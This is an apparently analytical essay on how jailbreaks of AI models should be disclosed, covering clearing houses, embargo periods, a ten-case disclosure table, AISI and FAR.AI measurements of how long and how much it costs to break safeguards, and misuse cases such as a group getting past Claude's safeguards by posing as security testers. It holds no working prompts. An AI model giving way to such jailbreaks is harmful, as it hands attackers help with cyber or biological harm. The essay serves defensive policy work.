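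The White House (2026) launched the clearing house on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the time, the administration had not said which agency would run the program from day to day. In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

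That month CISA and the Treasury introduced a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and helps officials validate reports, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). A clearing house for jailbreaks would need a similar tool. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's developers that people could flood the system with reports that differed only slightly in wording. Exact matching would miss most of these, so the researchers recommended comparing the meaning of reports.

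### A store of working attacks

Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. They reduce the risk by not storing reports on their own site. But they also describe connections that would let recipients search for reports and export them in bulk, which seems to require somebody to store the reports. Sending a report to three labs and CERT/CC also creates four more copies, each of which could leak.

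The clearing house Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be a more tempting target for attackers, because it would handle jailbreaks for every major lab and, they suggest, might also host shared data for training classifiers. Attackers can already look for similar collections at Gray Swan, 0DIN and the labs themselves. But a theft from the clearing house could be worse than most, because it might expose working attacks on several companies' models before any of them had a fix.

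The clearing house could limit the damage by storing less material. Graders need to read the model's dangerous answers once, but the clearing house doesn't need to keep them after grading. It could pass the full prompts to the affected labs and keep only a few, encrypted, for testing fixes. The labs could keep the training data for classifiers. Gold Eagle has a similar problem with software flaws, and SC Media noted when Gold Eagle launched that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

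### Labs' reasons to stay out

Labs are not obliged to join any of these systems, but their refusal would hurt some functions more than others. CERT/CC can warn a company without being asked, and it can publish a note about a company that never replies. A new clearing house could do the same, but it would need the labs' cooperation to pay bounties, share defenses and use test accounts that the labs would not ban. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each lab to promise to join a shared severity scale if its competitors do, which would keep the first lab from looking worse merely because it was the only one measured.

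Some labs may stay out of a shared reporting system because written reports could help people sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives labs a reason not to even acknowledge reports. As evidence that labs worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI backed away from it after public criticism.

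OpenAI's testimony shows that a leading lab wanted less liability, but not that any lab has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. SpaceXAI could just as easily have failed to answer Barton-Cooper's report because nobody was checking the inbox. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown how much it explains.

A clearing house would keep its own dated record of each report, so a lab would gain little by refusing to reply, and ignoring a documented warning might look worse in court than fixing the problem slowly. But a lab might refuse to fund or assist a body that creates such records. Legislators could stop plaintiffs from using the reports, which would probably make labs more willing to take part, but people harmed by a model would then lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect a lab's technical discussions with the clearing house while letting a court see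 that a report was made and when.

### When to end the embargo

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the embargo should allow a reasonable time for repairs, but do not propose a number of days. The student's jailbreak shows why a number is hard to choose. Suppose one lab blocks it within a week. A second retrains its model, and after three months the attack works one time in ten instead of nine. A third never answers. Publishing the method after the first repair would expose the other two labs' users, but if the student waits for every lab to finish, she may never be able to publish.

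The clearing house can avoid both problems by setting a fixed date, counted from the day the labs receive the report, and publishing only the basic facts then, such as which models the jailbreak affected. It would withhold the method until the repairs work well enough. If one lab still has no defense against a biological jailbreak on that date, the clearing house might give it a single short extension.

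The clearing house would also have to decide how well a repair must work. It could hold back some of the student's prompts to test the repairs, as Transluce's policy allows, and publish the attack's success rates before and after the repairs. The second lab would then get credit for a large improvement but couldn't call the flaw fixed.

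## What each arrangement did for defenders and for attackers

The table compares ten cases from 2023 to 2026 by who paid for the research, who heard the findings first, how long publication was delayed, what was published and how the developers responded.

| Case | Who paid | Who heard first | Wait before publication | What came out | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon attack, 2023 | US government agencies; a nonprofit supplied computing | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | A few days | Method, code and some working strings | General promises, no complete fix |
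| ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | Google DeepMind and universities | OpenAI | 90 days | Method | Unclear to outsiders |
| Commercial interfaces, 2024 | Mostly Google DeepMind | Every service known to be vulnerable | Until defenses were in place | Method and possible defenses | OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces |
| Many-shot jailbreak, 2024 | Anthropic | Other AI developers | Not disclosed | Method | Anthropic added protections first |
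| Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | AISI and AI labs | The sponsoring labs | About a month for the first ranking | Results and a few examples | Labs could test new models on the full set |
| Biology bounties, 2024–2026 | Anthropic or OpenAI | The company that pays | No end date | What the company approves | Anthropic redesigned its classifiers; OpenAI announced no results from its first three rounds |
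| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, 2025 | A nonprofit employer | The affected companies | Several months, at the finder's choice | Results without the prompt | Mixed; xAI sent an automated reply |
| Pliny's Fable 5 post, 2026 | No known payer | The public | None | Example answers | Anthropic disputed the claim |
| AISI's attack on classifiers, 2026 | British government | Anthropic and OpenAI | At least six weeks | Main idea and success rates | Both reproduced it and began work on defenses |
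| Amazon's Fable 5 report, 2026 | Amazon | Anthropic, then US officials | No agreed period | General accounts by other people | A new classifier in about three weeks |

In every case except Pliny's post, at least one developer knew about the attack before the public did. Outsiders still cannot tell what that post proved.

In the biology bounties, unlike the other arrangements, one company pays for the attack, learns of it first and decides whether to tell anyone else. Anthropic had the same control over its own jailbreak in 2024 and chose to brief its competitors, but a bounty participant cannot make that choice.

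Whether a fix was ready by publication had little to do with the length of the wait. The kind of flaw seems to matter more. There was no complete fix after a few days in 2023 or after at least six weeks in 2026, and ChatGPT still had the memorized text after 90 days. The 2024 interface flaw, which was in ordinary software, had working defenses before publication.

A few prominent groups that find serious attacks have also become more careful about what they release, as a comparison of the Carnegie Mellon group with AISI shows. Other researchers still publish attack code.

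Developers responded most visibly to finders they already worked with, such as AISI and the 2024 interface team. But those finders also had strong evidence and a forthcoming publication, so ten cases are not enough to tell whether the relationship, the evidence or the publication prompted the response.

### How long experts need to break a model

The clearest measurements of safeguards come from AISI, whose experts try to find a universal jailbreak and record how long it takes. They count a jailbreak as strong when the model's answers to forbidden requests are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In May 2024 the institute found four widely used chatbots highly vulnerable even to basic attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

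AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse by exploiting a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether the same company made both, so the comparison shows how far the best safeguards had come but not how much any one developer had improved.

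Most safeguards had not improved that much. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk in late 2025, Davies estimated that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful ones. A recent model might take 30 minutes or five hours, depending on the company. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

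Results from 2026 concern cyberattacks, where AISI had earlier found safeguards easier to bypass than in biology. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbroken model could carry out long hacking tasks and seemed to lose no ability.

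These times don't form a single trend. For its tests of GPT-5.6, AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the system that monitors answers, and live notice of what the classifiers had flagged. A criminal wouldn't have that access and would probably need much longer. AISI's staff also get better with practice, which makes newer models look weaker than they are. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

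FAR.AI measures money instead of time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic parts and built a program that recombines them. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker with the same program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyberattacks alone. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

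AISI broke GPT-5.6 in the same summer. This is probably consistent with FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI's program recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones and had privileged information. Both results suggest that the best safeguards now stop an attacker who relies on published techniques, but not a skilled team that knows how the safeguards work.

### Repairs

No developer regularly publishes how long it takes to fix a jailbreak, so the evidence consists of single cases.

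OpenAI's own testing is the most detailed case. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on hacking tasks. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, almost exactly the same as without a jailbreak, and 10.0% with the safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none. Four private testing organizations also began work on June 3, 2026, and the company says it dealt with all their findings before the release, so those repairs took weeks at most.

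AISI's jailbreaks were harder to deal with. OpenAI reproduced the ones AISI reported and worked on blocking them, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated the safeguards on its previous model, GPT-5.5, several times after AISI broke them, but that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the final repair worked.

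Anthropic's researchers have published a result that is less favorable to their employer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AISI's attack on three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers. The latest classifier missed between 92% and 100% of the attacks. The paper came out in May 2026, about three months after AISI's paper, and AISI had warned Anthropic before publishing its own.

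Anthropic may still have strengthened its safeguards. Zhu and colleagues used only 25 harmful requests and scored each exchange separately, so their test could not show whether Anthropic had followed AISI's recommendation to look for suspicious patterns across many requests. A real attacker might also have lost the account. Still, the result supports AISI's prediction that no single patch would remove the weakness.

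There is little documentation of whether fixed jailbreaks later return. 0DIN's falling counts for successive Claude models suggest that most old attacks on Claude stay fixed or get harder. But a newer model can be slightly weaker in some areas. On severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers gave acceptable answers 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It was also much less likely than GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless questions, which may partly explain the lower score.

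### Did disclosure or spending make the difference?

The developers in FAR.AI's comparison could all read the same research. Some parts of FAR.AI's attacks came from public forums and code collections that a person could find in about 15 minutes. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack that other companies already defended against. Google and SpaceXAI had as much public warning as Anthropic and OpenAI, but only Google's and SpaceXAI's models broke, so publication was not enough to protect them.

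The strength of safeguards also varied within a single company. AISI found that one model could take far longer to break on biology than on other subjects, although published jailbreaks are rarely specific to biology. Companies had built extra monitoring for biology and much less for most other requests. In data from Gray Swan's contest, a model's general ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them.

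The sums involved support this. OpenAI's automated search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one type of AI processor. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that would cost $700,000, about four times the prize fund of Gray Swan's 2025 contest.

But even with all that computing, OpenAI missed weaknesses that AISI's experts found. The experts broke the model in every round, and OpenAI changed its safeguards after each set of findings. The comparison is unequal because the experts had privileged access. AISI also lists faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks among the reasons some safeguards improved. Money and outside findings therefore seem to complement each other.

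Companies also keep testing their models with outsiders' attacks long after the first fix. Zhu and colleagues tested Claude models with 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty, government testers and academic papers, including work by the Carnegie Mellon group. Only the academic jailbreaks had to be public for Anthropic to use them. The evidence that disclosure helps defenders is therefore stronger for reporting attacks to the developer than for publishing them.

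Publication may still change how much a developer spends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's looser rules for cyberattack jailbreaks to outside pressure after the government restricted Fable 5, rather than the severity of the risk. That is plausible, but the rules could also differ because biological details are more dangerous to publish. Good evidence would need many similar jailbreaks with different publication dates and a record of when each developer fixed them. Researchers studying software had such data, but nobody has it for models.

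### Documented misuse

Criminals and terrorists use jailbreaks, though public accounts are few and give little detail. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking to help them repair weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

AI companies publish some cases themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organizations, getting past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as security testers. Anthropic did not report that this deception came from a published jailbreak, and the group probably did not need a research paper to think of it.

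Until recently, the overall effect on cyberattacks was hard to see. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had patched flaws at record rates over the summer, but attacks had not risen comparably.

That had changed two months later, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to easily available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

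Attackers can get a model from either source without a new jailbreak of a leading product. Someone who runs an open-weight model can disable its filters and cheaply train away its refusals. An illegal reseller lets attackers use a closed model without giving its developer their names, so they lose little if they are banned. The safeguards on the closed model's answers would normally still apply, and some of the reseller's customers may need a jailbreak as well. The agency does not say in its account how many do.

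Open models also make jailbreaking a closed model less useful to hackers. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Uren (2026) argues that this makes the debate about restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot, because restrictions can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from attackers.

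A few months' head start with the newest abilities gives defenders time to find and patch flaws before attackers have the same help. A published jailbreak of the latest model would take that time away. It would matter less if an open model already had the same abilities. A published jailbreak can also become more useful as models improve. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered a small Claude model's score on science tests by about a third, but lowered the strongest Claude model's score by only 7.7%.

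### Tracing misuse to published research

None of these accounts identifies a published jailbreak paper as the source of an attack. That is weak evidence that papers do no harm, because criminals rarely explain where they got a prompt and several people may have invented the same trick independently. Public techniques work on some products, as FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini show, and an attacker could use them without leaving a trace of their source.

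The NCSC's finding comes closer to documenting a link between security research and harm, although it does not concern jailbreaks. The agency says the hacking software that attackers now use was "originally designed for red teaming." One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. Investigators could make the connection because a program behaves in recognizable ways. A program also saves its users more work than a description of an attack does. This is a reason to be more cautious about releasing finished tools than about releasing findings.

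Even here, it is hard to say how much harm the tools added. The agency found that the tools exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no ability that a typical hacker lacks, but that they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

AI companies could produce better evidence about whether attackers use published jailbreaks. They have the prompts from accounts they ban for misuse, and at least Anthropic also keeps a collection of published attacks. By comparing the two, they could report what share of real attempts closely match an attack a researcher had published, and how soon after publication those attempts began. A sharp rise in matches in the weeks after publication would be hard to explain unless attackers had read the paper, though a single match would not prove that the attacker had.

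### What studies of software disclosure suggest

Without that evidence, the best guide is research on ordinary software. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure led software companies to patch sooner. Disclosure should also push an AI company to act if it can repair its model and cares about its reputation. It should have less effect on a company that does not know how to fix the flaw, and it cannot lead to repairs in copies of an open-weight model that others already hold.

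Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, questioned whether finding flaws helped in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If a program contains many flaws, attackers are unlikely to find the same one a researcher does. Publishing it then tells them about a flaw they might never have discovered, while fixing it leaves all the others. Rescorla found no clear evidence that programs ran out of flaws as people fixed them.

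Weakly protected models fit this description well. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models it tested, so blocking any one of them achieves little. The argument is less convincing for a general method, because two people are more likely to have the same idea than to write the same prompt. Other people independently found both the ChatGPT data flaw and the 2024 interface attack at about the same time as the researchers did. A repair that blocks a whole class of attacks also removes more than one attack from the supply.

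Some attacks seem to depend on unusual people, judging by Gray Swan's prompt injection contest. Keeping such an attack secret might protect users for longer than keeping a simple trick secret.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain most if they can use the information and would not have found it otherwise. Defenders gain most if a good solution exists, they have the resources to find it, and they can spread it to everyone who needs it. Software usually meets these three conditions for defenders, which is one reason its culture favors disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that AI research would be the same.

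The developer of a closed model can install a repair for every user at once, whereas a software patch helps only those who install it. But finding a repair that works is harder for a closed model than for software, and often harder than distributing it. Repairs for open-weight models are hard both to find and to get to every user. Since 2020, AI agents have also begun to let people with little skill use attacks they could not have programmed themselves.

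### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak of one closed model and tells the developer on the first day. The calculation covers 360 days and makes these assumptions:

- The jailbreak causes 10 units of harm a day once its method is public, for as long as it works.
- It causes 5 units a day if only one criminal group knows it.
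- If the developer repairs the flaw, the repair comes on day 30 and works completely. Otherwise the jailbreak works all year.
- Without a publication date, the chance of a repair falls by half, because the developer is under less pressure.
- "Rediscovery" is the chance that a criminal group has the same jailbreak from the first day.

This example assumes a 90% chance of repair and an 80% chance of rediscovery. If the researcher publishes the method immediately, a repaired flaw causes 30 × 10 = 300 units of harm and an unrepaired one causes 3,600. The expected harm is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 3,600 = 630 units.

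With a 45-day embargo, only the criminal group can exploit a flaw that gets repaired, and only for 30 days, so the expected harm is 0.8 × 30 × 5 = 120. If the flaw is not repaired, the expected harm is 0.8 × 45 × 5 = 180 during the embargo and 315 × 10 = 3,150 afterward, or 3,330 in total. Across both cases, the expected harm is 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 3,330 = 441.

With permanent secrecy, the chance of repair drops to 45%. An unrepaired flaw causes harm of 0.8 × 360 × 5 = 1,440, because the criminal group can use it all year. The overall expected harm is 0.45 × 120 + 0.55 × 1,440 = 846.

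The last column of the table adds another option, in which the researcher announces after 45 days that the jailbreak exists and whether the developer has fixed it, but never publishes the method.

| Chance of repair | Chance of rediscovery | Publish method at once | Publish method after 45 days | Permanent secrecy | Publish only the basic facts after 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 630 | 331 | 106 | 32 |
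| 90% | 80% | 630 | 441 | 846 | 252 |
| 20% | 10% | 2,940 | 2,541 | 164 | 147 |
| 20% | 80% | 2,940 | 2,688 | 1,308 | 1,176 |

Immediate publication of the method leads to more expected harm than the embargo in every row. Even if it led the developer to finish the repair in 15 days instead of 30, expected harm in the first two rows would fall only to 495.

The embargo is better than permanent secrecy only when a repair is likely and the chance of rediscovery is above 35%. If a repair is unlikely, secrecy is better even when rediscovery is likely, because publication usually gives everyone an attack that still works.

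The embargo's advantage also depends entirely on the assumption that a publication date makes the developer more likely to repair the flaw. Without that effect, secrecy would cause less harm than the embargo in all four rows. Arora and colleagues' result makes some effect of this kind likely, but nobody has measured it for AI companies.

Publishing only the basic facts causes the least harm in every row, partly because the example assumes that the facts put as much pressure on the developer as publishing the method would, and that they don't help attackers. But a developer might find it easier to dismiss a claim that nobody can test, unless a trusted outsider confirms it. Even a short description can give a capable attacker a useful hint.

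The example leaves out the main benefits of publishing a method. Other developers could test their own models against it, and researchers could use it to build better defenses, as HarmBench did with the Carnegie Mellon attack. Large enough benefits could outweigh the extra harm in the first two rows, but they would have to be enormous to outweigh it in the last two.

Real cases fall in different rows. The 2024 interface flaw resembles the second row because it had a good chance of repair and a second group had already found it. AISI's attack on classifiers is nearer the fourth row because a complete repair was unlikely and AISI suspected that capable attackers were working on similar ideas. In that row, AISI's decision to publish the main idea without the working details is close to the least harmful option. For copies of an open-weight model, the chance of repair is zero.

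These chances also change with time. If language models help attackers rediscover jailbreaks sooner, as Project Zero has found with software flaws, more jailbreaks will move from the first and third rows to the second and fourth. Permanent secrecy would then protect users less than it does now, but publishing the full method would still be the better choice only when developers can repair the flaw.
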